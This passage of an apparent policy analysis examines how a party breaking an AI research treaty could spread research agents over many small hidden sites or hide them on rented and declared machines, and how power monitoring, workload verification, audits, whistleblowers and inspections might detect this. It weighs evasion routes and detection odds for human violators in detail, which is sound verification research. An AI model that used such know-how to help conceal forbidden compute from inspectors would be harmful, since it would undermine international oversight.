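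Idle capacity could be a bigger loss. Kimi K3 needs 32 H100s for a single copy, which leaves 68 for experiments at a site with 100. If each agent keeps one H100 busy with experiments, the site can support only 68 agents, though its copy of the model could serve about 330. A hundred such sites can run 6,800 agents in total. In one building, the same 10,000 chips could support about 9,100 agents, because they would share 27 or 28 copies of the model instead of 100.

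The sites could reduce this loss of a quarter by running more agents with fewer experiments each, using spare inference capacity to produce rollouts, or sharing copies over the internet. A smaller model would also help. But some fragmentation will remain, since an experiment that needs 60 chips has to wait if two sites each have 40 free.

### Repairs

Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At this rate, the number of failures per day is

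number of chips × 24 / 50,000.

At that rate, 10,000 chips have 4.8 failures a day, wherever they are. A site with 100 of them has a failure about every 21 days.

In one building, a small crew can deal with five failures a day. If the chips are spread over a hundred sites and a technician can visit one site a day, repairs would still need only five technicians on duty, or seven employees in total to cover weekends. Keeping someone at every site around the clock would take at least 420 employees, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40. Each of them would know about a hidden site and might reveal it.

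Repairs would also take longer. Suppose each failure puts a 32-chip model copy out of action for two days until a technician arrives. Then about 300 chips, or 3% of the total, would be out of use at any time. If repairs took four hours, about 26 would be. Even 3% is a modest loss, and that estimate is too high for the chips that run experiments, where a fault may stop only one machine.

Meta's figure comes from training, in which chips run under heavy load for weeks and depend on one another, so a single failure can interrupt the whole run. Inference may wear out chips at a different rate, and a failure there interrupts only the agents using that copy of the model. A small site would also suffer power cuts and broken internet connections, which Meta's figure doesn't reflect because it comes from a large data centre. Still, the failure rate would have to be several times higher before repairs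 became a serious obstacle.

### A full set of weights at every site

Every site that runs its own copy of the model holds the complete weights, so a thief needs to succeed at only one site. K3's files would fit on a single large disk. Stealing K3 would be pointless because anyone can download it, but theft becomes a serious risk once the effort has trained a better model and sent it to all its sites.

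If each site has a 1% chance of losing its weights in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred sites loses them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping the total risk at 1% would require each site to be about a hundred times safer. But small sites are likely to be less well protected, since a violator can't easily afford a hundred sets of guards and security specialists.

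If someone stole the model's weights, the violator would lose its lead, and a criminal group or another state might end up with a model the treaty was meant to prevent. Treaty designers should count this as a separate harm of dispersal. Splitting a copy between sites would mean no single site held all the weights, but it would bring back the heavy traffic between layers. Sharing fewer copies among the sites would reduce the risk of theft with much less traffic than splitting, although more agents would stop work when one copy failed.

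### Which costs grow with the number of sites

The following figures are for 10,000 H100s running K3, with at least one copy at every site and the same 1% risk of theft at each.

| | 1 site | 100 sites | 300 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failures per day in total | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Average time between failures at one site | 5 hours | 3 weeks | 9 weeks |
| H100s that hold model copies | about 900 | 3,200 | 9,600 |
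| Chance of at least one theft per year | 1% | 63% | 95% |

The number of failures, the spare parts needed and the electricity for the chips depend mainly on how many chips there are. Duplicated work, waiting and most quality control depend on how many agents work together, which also follows from the number of chips. Installation, travel, guards, exposure to theft and the minimum number of model copies grow with the number of sites.

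At 300 sites, the copies of the model take up nearly all the chips and leave only 400 for experiments. A violator could spread across more sites by using a smaller model or sharing copies between sites. But with a model of K3's size at every site, memory would limit dispersal long before the difficulty of coordinating agents did.

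## Could the agents run on rented or declared machines instead?

A violator could probably run research agents on rented or declared machines without standing out, because these agents use computing much as commercial coding agents do. The experiments are harder to hide there, since many involve training, which inspectors can detect fairly well. Inspectors would have to find out who ordered the work or what the agents wrote to recognise forbidden research that runs as inference.

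### Research without hidden buildings

A violator can rent chips from cloud providers and load its own model on them, or it can pay a model developer by the token. A state can also mix research agents in with the customer traffic of a declared data centre. In all these cases the chips are where their owners say they are, so chip accounting won't show a gap.

Renting is also affordable. At $2 per H100-hour, renting 10,000 H100s costs about $175 million a year. Buying them costs about $500 million, so renting is cheaper for an effort that lasts less than about three years. But cloud providers keep contracts, payment records and usage logs, and they can cut a customer off at once. A violator that loads an improved model on rented machines also has to trust the provider not to lose the weights.

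What inspectors allow on such machines determines how much of the effort could move there. In the earlier example of 10,000 H100-equivalents, only about 750 run the agents and the rest run experiments. If inspectors permit inference but not training, the violator could move the work of those 750, plus any experiments that only involve inference, such as evaluations and data filtering. It would still need other machines for experiments that train models. An effort with more agents and fewer experiments could move a larger share of its work.

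### Why research agents look like coding agents

A commercial coding agent reads a code base, edits it, runs tests and reads the output. A research agent does the same, often with the same model. Writing a line of payroll software takes about as much computation as writing a line of training code.

Inspectors could look for unusual patterns of use, such as long sessions, thousands of agents at once, or steady activity through the night. But commercial customers have good reasons for all of these. Companies such as Cursor already use teams of agents, and any company can leave its agents working overnight.

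Even the text may not show whether a project is forbidden. A bank might use coding agents to train a model that detects fraud, and a student might use them to repeat a published experiment. Both would produce code much like that of a forbidden project, so a treaty would have to define which kinds of AI research it bans before anyone could check for them.

Most technical methods for checking declared machines are meant to distinguish training a model from running one (inference). The bandwidth caps that Scher and Thiergart proposed are one example. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead measured the electric current that a chip draws. Their program first decides whether the chip is doing AI work, and then whether that work is training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on families of models that were new to it. But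 even a program that was always right would classify a research agent as inference, so it would not distinguish the agent from other uses of a model.

### What the supply current reveals

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a method that looks more promising at first. The monitor checks whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared, rather than trying to recognise training.

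Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The chip ran a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts, writing tokens and sitting idle. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to recordings of this work alone, with no examples of training. The monitor used this statistical model to score each five-second stretch of current by how much it differed from the declared work. It flagged stretches above a certain score and raised an alarm if it flagged three out of five consecutive stretches.

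The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways, such as by alternating it with inference. In a longer test, Kimpson hid episodes of training lasting five seconds to four minutes among declared inference. The monitor caught all 188 episodes that counted towards the result, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

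Permitted inference passes this check because the monitor compares the current it measures with recordings of permitted inference. If a data centre has declared that it runs a certain model for coding agents, a research agent using that model will also read prompts and write tokens. Kimpson didn't test whether the monitor could tell research agents from other users. It almost certainly couldn't, because the type of calculation is the same even though the text means something different.

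A narrower declaration might help a little. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference recordings, the monitor flagged all of it as undeclared. So if a site had declared only short chats, inspectors might notice agents with very long prompts. But this wouldn't work at a data centre that serves commercial coding agents, because it would have to declare the same type of work that research agents do.

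The method could still force a violator to move its training experiments off machines declared for inference. That would matter because those experiments may need most of the chips. However, a test on one chip with a small model is far from a working inspection system. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 alarms a day. The actual rate could be far lower or higher, since the estimate rests on a single alarm.

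Inspectors would also have to supervise the reference recordings. Kimpson found that if the recordings include some training, the monitor can miss hidden training without any warning. A commercial operator that serves many models would need to record every type of work it declares, and Kimpson didn't test how well the method works in that case.

### Checking a sample of the work

To judge the purpose of inference, someone or something has to look at the text. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats the use of approved models for banned purposes as the hardest violation to detect. It proposes roughly the following procedure for states that don't trust each other:

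1. Devices on the data centre's network cables compute a hash of the data that passes through. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, but doesn't reveal what the data is.
2. The inspectors receive the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
3. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random. The operator has to load the matching data into a sealed computer system, which checks it against the hashes.
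4. The sealed system reruns the model on the recorded prompts to confirm that it produces the recorded output.
5. A program compares the text with the rules of the agreement. The inspectors see only a result whose form both sides have agreed on, such as "pass" or "fail".

The rerun can expose an operator that used a different model from the one it declared. Only the last step can expose research agents, because a forbidden project that uses an approved model will pass all the other steps.

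Random sampling works well if the program in the last step is good. Suppose a declared data centre has 100,000 H100-equivalents and 750 of them run forbidden research agents. If a share f of the work is forbidden and the inspectors draw n samples, the chance that they draw at least one forbidden sample is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If forbidden research makes up 0.75% of the work being sampled, checking 1,000 samples gives a more than 99.9% chance of catching the violator. That chance falls to 53% if the program recognises only one in ten samples of forbidden research. Inspectors who repeated the check every day would still have a 99% chance of catching the violator within a week.

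False alarms are a bigger problem than missed samples. Under the system described in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, automatic screening would cover millions of workloads a day. If it wrongly flagged one honest workload in a thousand, every million honest workloads would produce a thousand false alarms. The actual error rate may be higher, because honest coding so closely resembles AI research. The draft notes that inspectors can't treat every anomaly as a treaty violation, and it recommends that the parties agree in advance on how to investigate.

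The recording devices are further along than the program that would judge the text. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give a design for sites with 100,000 or more chips. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. They leave it to others to determine whether the recorded work is allowed. They also point out that devices at the boundary of a data centre are meant to stop results from getting out unrecorded, and don't directly prevent secret work inside. Agents' research findings may be harder to contain than a new model's weights, because they take up far less data.

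A cryptographic proof could replace the rerun. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. If that is the overhead in computing, proving one response in a thousand would add 7% to 9.5% to total computing. The proof would show which model produced a response, but inspectors would still have to work out what the response was for.

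### Auditing how companies use their computing

Auditors could trace computing back to whoever ordered it instead of examining individual responses. Under Dean and Larsen's November 2026 proposal, for example, AI companies would log all their work, sort it by purpose, publish the totals and have an independent auditor check them.

The log would list the user, the type of chip and the chip-hours for every job. For research jobs, it would also include the code and data. For inference jobs, it would include the model, the number of tokens and usually the text, unless the company had promised the customer not to keep the text. The company would then use AI and human reviewers to decide which jobs helped make AI more capable.

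Dean and Larsen give an example of what a company might publish, and a second in which the company has moved computing away from capabilities research to slow down.

| Use of computing | Ordinary example | Slowed-down example |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic that the company also trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
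| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

This system suits research agents better than the electrical methods do, because it counts inference as capabilities research when the inference is used for that purpose. A company that replaced training experiments with thousands of research agents would have to report the agents under the same heading as the experiments.

The obvious way to cheat is to label capabilities research as something else. To discourage this, each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 1% of the computing outside that category went to disguised research, a sample of 30 would include some of it 26% of the time. With a new disclosure every two weeks, the chance of sampling some of it at least once in a year would exceed 99.9%. But the auditor would still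 have to realise that the project's description was false.

Dean and Larsen think the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, since a company under a cap would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. This would be a good result for a policy that aims to cut capabilities research from two-thirds of a company's computing to a fifth, but less good for a ban. For a company with Anthropic's 2025 R&D budget, 6% would be about 14,000 H100s, more than the whole hidden effort in the earlier example. The 6% is also an early estimate for a system that no company has tried, and Dean and Larsen say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

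A company could also hide research in the customer category. Lifland warns that a company under restrictions might use another company's public models for its own AI research, or let its own public models do the research and then bring the results back in. A slowdown would make this easier because customer traffic would grow, from 19% to 51% of the computing in Dean and Larsen's examples. An auditor who checks one company can see that a customer bought a lot of tokens, but would need reliable information about the customer to know whether it is working for a rival.

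### Know-your-customer rules

Know-your-customer rules require a business to verify who its customers are. Governments have long imposed them on banks to make money laundering harder. A cloud provider with similar duties would check the identity and ownership of any customer renting many AI chips, keep records, and report suspicious orders to the authorities.

The United States moved in this direction on 19 November 2026, when an export-control rule on remote access to AI chips came into force. BIS (2026), the part of the US Commerce Department that issued the rule, says it aims to stop customers from getting around limits on chip shipments by using data centres in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to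 provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s.

This gives suppliers and data centres a reason to find out where their customers are based, but not what the customers do with the chips, so it falls short of a full know-your-customer rule. In January 2024 the Commerce Department came closer to one when it proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models. It had not adopted the proposal by mid-2025. Even if adopted, the reporting duty would not have covered research agents, because it applied to training.

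The European Union's AI Act regulates companies that supply or use AI models and systems, and doesn't require a company that only rents out chips to investigate its customers. China's Cybersecurity Law requires real-name registration for many online services, and the large Chinese cloud providers ask their customers for it. Knowing a customer's name is useful, but it doesn't show whether that customer's coding agents are doing forbidden research. If the Chinese or US government itself broke an agreement, it could tell its own providers not to report anything. These rules are therefore most useful against a violator that rents abroad.

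They are weak if a customer divides its order among several providers, each of which sees only a small part. The US rule partly deals with this by adding up the computing at "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and data as a single system. That makes sense for a training run, but sites that run research agents needn't be linked.

Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect developers who split up or modify their work to avoid regulation. This may well be true for training, but to detect independent agents, providers would probably have to rely more on business records, such as those showing common owners and payments. No provider has all of these records, so an agreement would need a central body to add up each customer's orders across the industry.

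A provider in a country outside the agreement would have no duty to report to that body. The US rule partly addresses this because it applies to chips wherever they are. Morrison Foerster explain that it also covers later changes in how a data centre uses its chips, and that data centres already over the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". A coalition that controlled the supply of chips could put similar pressure on providers in other countries, but it would have less influence over a provider that already had all the chips it wanted.

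### Privacy and trade secrets

Inspecting what agents write raises serious objections. Customers give AI models medical records, legal documents and unreleased software, and many would stop using a service if foreign inspectors could read their files. AI companies also worry that an inspector who read the right file could take home a valuable discovery, since an improvement to a training method may be only a few kilobytes of code. That would be bad for the agreement too, because inspections meant to slow AI research would spread its results.

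The usual reply is that the inspectors don't have to read the confidential data. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which that data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form, and the inspectors receive only hashes and results in a format agreed beforehand. The design assumes that each side will try to cheat, so neither has to trust a chip made by the other. It requires guards, cameras and regular physical inspections.

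This reply is stronger for trade secrets than for customers' privacy. Cankaya and colleagues note that the operator has to store all the hashed data for as long as the agreement requires. A company could then no longer promise to delete its customers' conversations immediately. False alarms are another difficulty, because people may have to read the text when the automatic check can't settle a case. A thousand false alarms a day would expose a lot of innocent work.

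Inspectors could limit the intrusion by examining only the largest accounts. At $2 per H100-hour, the 750 H100-equivalents that run the agents in the earlier example would cost about $13 million a year. Few customers spend that much, so nearly all of them would keep their privacy. But a violator could avoid inspection by spreading its work over many accounts, just as it could get around a limit on site size by using many sites. Inspecting only the largest accounts would work only if providers could reliably tell which accounts were controlled by the same party.

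None of this is ready for use in a treaty. The field is active, and more than 100 researchers and engineers met at *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) in May to discuss ways to check AI systems without full access to them. But David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools can't be deployed today. A treaty to pause training would probably have to shut data centres down at first, and better tools would allow them to reopen. The same choice would arise with research agents, but governments would have to switch off inference, which businesses and the public use every day.

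Military data centres may be the hardest case. Governments are unlikely to let a rival's equipment record what their armed forces ask an AI model, however well the system protects secrets. If an agreement exempted these sites from checks on content, a state could run research agents there without hiding any chips.

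## Are many small sites harder to find than one large one?

Each small site is harder to find than a large one, and satellites will probably miss it. But a hundred sites give inspectors a hundred chances to find one, and each site involves suppliers, electricians and neighbours who might talk. For a company, splitting the work across many sites could easily make exposure more likely. A state has a better chance of staying hidden, because it controls its own utilities and can pressure its citizens to keep quiet.

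A violator needs hidden sites mainly for experiments it can't run on rented or declared machines. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well each detection method works as a site shrinks from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 100. Their analysis covers both the single building and the hundred sites in the earlier example. They concluded that finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as the sites get smaller.

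### What satellites can see

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which has to be removed from the building. When Epoch AI maps large data centres from satellite images, it looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Koopmanschap and Barten concentrate on the cooling equipment because it best distinguishes a data centre from other buildings.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. Operators remove that much heat with rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The site needs only about 2,000 square metres, and US commercial buildings of that size rarely have a cooling tower. So a row of towers next to a fairly small building is a good clue that it houses AI chips.

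Smaller sites can use more common equipment, and the clue disappears.

| H100-equivalents | Heat | Typical cooling | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 square metres, 3% of the rest |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, including hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
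| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Packaged units on 43% of buildings |

The smallest sites fit in a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from above. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but their pictures also show only the outside of a building, and a state can refuse to let them fly over.

The evidence that satellites can detect data centres as small as 10 megawatts comes from a program Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to classify buildings in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

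Four misses are a small sample. The largest missed site was 3.2 megawatts, so the program might start to work anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis. It shows that sites of that size can be detected, but not how small a site anyone could find. More effort might reveal smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have secret methods.

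The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect the larger size to be hard to conceal. They describe the effect of deliberate concealment as very uncertain. Inspectors might therefore miss even a single large site, and the 90% chance of discovery used for it below is an assumption.

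Public searches have found only some of the large sites. Epoch AI's map accounts for about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it covers only sites big enough to check from public sources. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that some data centres are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing power.

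A violator doesn't need a hundred sites to escape satellite detection, because ten one-megawatt sites would be in the range where Clymer's program found nothing. The central training site described earlier, at 0.5 to 1.8 megawatts, would also be in that range. Splitting the effort further would help only against other detection methods.

### What electricity records can show

AI chips that run day and night draw unusually steady power, which may show up in a utility's records even if the building looks ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that this helps much with small sites. At 10 megawatts, a hidden site would stand out from most customers but still resemble smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has counted 137. At 1 megawatt, it would resemble a large hospital or a cold store. At 100 kilowatts, they write, its power use would not distinguish it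 from millions of mid-sized US businesses.

Dan Parshall of the Canary Institute reaches a much more hopeful conclusion in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, published in November 2026. The smallest site Parshall considers has 16 H100s and would draw about 26 kilowatts at the meter, including an extra 60% for cooling. That is the usage of 20 American homes, so the site could hardly be in a house. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million US commercial buildings draw more than 25 kilowatts on average.

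"Millions" therefore looks too high for a 100-kilowatt load. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 commercial and industrial sites in the United States average more than 128 kilowatts. That is still many sites, but most of them use far more power by day than by night. Utilities measure this with the load factor, the average load divided by the peak. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, while a site that runs its chips around the clock has one close to 1.

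In a sample of 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical load factor above 0.9. If the same share held for all 492,000 US buildings of that size, inspectors would have about 3,700 to check, which is manageable given that the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. The true number is very uncertain, though, because the sample isn't representative, and a model of the whole US building stock puts the number below ten.

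Utilities have found smaller loads than these. Sacramento's utility helped police search for cannabis growers by giving them lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts. In British Columbia, growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that this took some 4,000 sites of 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility there compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

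The Canadian case is less relevant than it looks because the utility was searching for unmetered power, whereas the operator of a hidden AI site could pay its electricity bills. Inspectors would then have to recognise the site by how much power it uses and when, as in Sacramento.

Parshall's more sensitive methods are also better at detecting training than research agents. During training, power use rises and falls regularly with each step, and the right instruments can pick out this pulse among other loads nearby. In Parshall's models, chips that only ran inference had no steady pulse. The agents' experiments might still reveal a site if they involve long training runs. Otherwise, inspectors can use only the average load and the load factor, which don't depend on what the chips are computing.

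Both become less useful if the site shares a meter with a much larger customer. Parshall assumes that a utility would notice only additions of 20% or more to a customer's load. Below that threshold, inspectors would have to visit possible hosts at random. The table shows how many visits would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one site if the violator wanted to complete a 10²⁶-operation training run within two years.

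| H100s at each site | Sites needed | Random inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1 | 329 |
| 128 | 18 | 1,627 |
| 16 | 131 | 2,649 |

Going from one site to 131 makes the inspectors' work about eight times as hard. The small sites have over 300 times as many possible hosts, but inspectors have 131 targets instead of one. So dispersal helps the violator here, but the difficulty of finding a site grows much less than the number of possible hosts.

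Parshall's figures imply about 21,000 possible hosts for a site with 128 H100s. If a hundred of them held sites of roughly that size, inspectors would need about 630 random visits to have a 95% chance of finding one. Parshall allows two years for this because the training run takes that long. Research agents can produce useful results within weeks, so inspectors might want to finish sooner.

These numbers hold only if inspections always find any chips present and utilities always notice a 20% increase. When Parshall tried a very simple test on real meter data, it missed 17% to 26% of the added loads. Allowing for these misses roughly doubles the number of inspections.

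A more serious limitation is that the method depends on accurate meter readings. Parshall considers only domestic searches in which the authorities trust the readings, and leaves out sites that generate their own power. A government that runs hidden sites can alter the records before foreign inspectors see them. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation. The method could therefore work well for a government checking companies in its own country, but hardly at all for one checking another government.

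### People who might talk

People can reveal a site that no instrument would detect. Baker and colleagues list those who would probably know about undeclared computing, including researchers, the officials who ordered the project, and construction, maintenance and security staff. Chip and power suppliers would also know something, as would employees who handle purchasing, finance and legal matters.

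Baker and colleagues expect computing split over many small sites to be hard to detect with satellites and inspections. They think whistleblower programmes and checks on each chip's chain of custody could still work, because a widely scattered effort would probably need many accomplices. Rahman makes a similar argument and expects an operation's exposure to grow in proportion to its number of sites.

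A hundred small sites may not need many more staff than one large one, since a small travelling crew could handle all the repairs. But every site also needs a landlord or host, an electrician and an internet provider. Suppose three of these people at each site could notice something odd, and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report is then 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. For a single building with 50 people who know about it, the chance is 22%. If fear cuts each person's chance of reporting to 0.01%, the chance of a report from any of the hundred sites falls to 3%.

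Baker and colleagues describe how a formal whistleblower programme could protect people from this kind of pressure. A company would have to send its relevant employees, one at a time, to a building that inspectors have secured. Every employee would go and stay for the same length of time, so a visit wouldn't mark anyone as an informant. Inside, employees could compare what their employer has declared about their work with what they actually do. They might expose a false declaration without having known of any violation.

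Paying informants can also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. Rahman notes that the US Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal exports of AI chips.

These programmes work less well against a state. A state would have no reason to send a secret site's staff to meet inspectors, and it could choose loyal people and tell each of them very little. For this reason, Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well any method that relies on people would work.

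Research agents make violations harder to detect by replacing some of the best-informed witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. An effort that automated most of its research might need only a few such people. It would still need electricians and technicians, but they might not know what the computers were doing. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring AI models that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove that behaviour from its own model, but the people who removed it would then know about the violation.

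Rahman has rated how well various countermeasures would work against dispersed training, if governments put them into practice.

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other non-state actors | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry that verifies locations | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
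| Registration of sites with a lot of chip memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four and rejects the last two. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but most should also hold for research agents. Bandwidth caps are the clear exception, because the agents' sites need to exchange so little data.

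No method in the table rates "high" against a state. Rahman thinks that no single method would defeat a determined state, but that together they would make dispersed training detectable again. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* goes further, calling it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret from the combined methods. That seems plausible for a company, but it is hard to see how several medium ratings justify so much confidence against a state, especially if the same government can interfere with all the methods at once.

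Intelligence agencies may do better because they don't need the suspected state's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence services. Scher and Thiergart consider spies, leaks and interviews highly feasible and think they could be in use within a year.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends that agencies start by looking for people and organisations likely to do forbidden research, rather than for buildings. Agencies could watch for unusual hiring or chip rentals, interview researchers and those close to them, and run sting operations that offer work on an illegal project. The paper compares this to past searches for secret weapons programmes, but predicts that AI research will be harder to find because data centres and chips are its only inputs with much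 of a physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips.

### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site that another party suspects. Wasil and colleagues separate methods that need little or no access, such as satellites, from those that need the suspected state's approval. Challenge inspections need approval, so a treaty has to settle in advance when a state may refuse one. A refusal would be suspicious but might not be enough to justify sanctions.

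Rahman cites as a precedent the nuclear inspections between the United States and Russia, in which each country allowed the other 18 inspections a year from 2011 to 2022. Those inspectors went to bases that the other side had already declared, but inspectors looking for hidden AI sites would first need to know where to go.

Inspectors limited to 18 visits a year would probably find nothing by choosing places at random. If there were a hundred hidden sites among 21,000 possible hosts, 36 visits over two years would give them about a 16% chance of finding at least one. A government could order hundreds of inspections of its own businesses, but it would be very unlikely to let a rival carry out hundreds on its territory. International inspectors would therefore depend on leads from whistleblowers, intelligence agencies or purchase records.

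Even small numbers of inspections have been hard to negotiate. In early 1963, during talks on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Scientists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each side had to decide how much doubt it could accept. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes both numbers as political judgements, since no technical expert had produced either. The treaty that countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections.

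Daley takes this as a warning that, in AI agreements, the access that reassures one side also gives it opportunities to spy on the other. This would be a particular problem for dispersed sites, because the possible hosts are ordinary factories, hospitals and offices. A rival with the right to inspect any of them at short notice could learn a lot that has nothing to do with AI.

### The chance of finding at least one site

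Suppose inspectors have the same chance p of finding each site in a given year, and finding one tells them nothing about the others. With n sites, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 100 sites independently has a 1% chance of being found in a given year (p = 1%), the chance that at least one is found is 63% in one year, as in the earlier example of stolen weights, and 87% over two. If a single large site would have a 90% chance of being found in a year, using 100 small sites instead lowers the violator's chance of discovery only if p is below about 2.3%, because 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.9. With more sites, p would have to be lower still.

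| Sites | H100-equivalents at each | Chance per site that gives a 90% total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 20.6% |
| 100 | 100 | 2.3% |
| 625 | 16 | 0.37% |

A company in a country with good electricity metering and a whistleblower programme might well face more than a 2.3% risk of detection at each site. If three people at each site each have a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the risk from reports alone is about 1.5%, and electricity records could add to that. For a state, 18 random inspections a year among 21,000 possible hosts add less than 0.1% per site. The rest of the risk depends on intelligence work, and there is no public estimate of how well that would detect small AI sites.

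The assumption that each site is found independently of the others is unrealistic, and dropping it can help either the inspectors or the violator. The sites may all escape detection for the same reason, in which case building more of them doesn't give inspectors more chances. Suppose there is an even chance that the inspectors' methods don't work on such sites at all, and that otherwise they find each one with a probability of 2%. The average probability of finding each site is still 1%, but the chance of finding at least one drops from 63% to 43%.

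The sites may all share a chip supplier, a company that pays the electricity bills, or a team of technicians, and investigators who discover such a link could find dozens of sites at once. Rahman thinks challenge inspections are especially useful against dispersed efforts because evidence from one site can expose the rest. The violator could use separate suppliers and staff for different groups of sites, but would then need more people, any of whom might reveal the violation.

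A discovery also matters more if it stops more of the effort. Finding the single large site ends the whole project, while finding one of a hundred small sites removes 1% of the chips and leaves the remaining agents running. With a p of 1%, inspectors would find one site a year on average. But if they could trace half of the network from the first site they found, the violator could expect to lose about a third of its sites in a year. Rahman recommends that inspectors visit all the suspected sites at the same time, since a dispersed training run can survive losing them one by one.

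### What one small site proves

Inspectors who find a small site may be unable to show that it belongs to a larger operation. If the site is above the declaration threshold, the government could blame a careless company for not registering it, impose a fine and promise to do better. If it is below the threshold, inspectors would have to prove that it was part of a forbidden joint effort.

Rahman acknowledges that dispersed training sites are hard to link to one another, even though they have to keep exchanging updates. Sites running research agents exchange very little, so they leave fewer traces of a connection. If the agents use an open-weight model, even finding the same weights at two sites doesn't show that the sites are connected.

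The most useful evidence would probably be the data on the machines. Two sites that hold the same unreleased model must have got it from a common source, and a shared list of research tasks would be hard to explain if the sites were unrelated. So inspectors need the right to examine what is on the chips and disks, as well as count them, and they need to arrive before anyone can erase the data. Such inspections would be much more intrusive than counting hardware, and would carry the same risks to trade secrets as inspections of declared data centres.

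The need for proof can greatly lower the inspectors' odds. If only one in five discoveries leads to convincing evidence, the effective p falls from 1% to 0.2%, and their chance of proving a violation within a year drops from 63% to 18%.

Parshall cites a rule from the theory of inspections for whether this is enough to deter anyone. A rational violator goes ahead if

chance of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty).

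If the chance of detection is 63%, cheating is worthwhile only when the gain is more than about 1.7 times the penalty. At 18%, it is worthwhile even when the penalty is four times the gain. A government that expected automated research to give it a lasting lead over its rivals might value the gain so highly that even a 63% chance would not deter it.

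## What does dispersal do to declaration thresholds?

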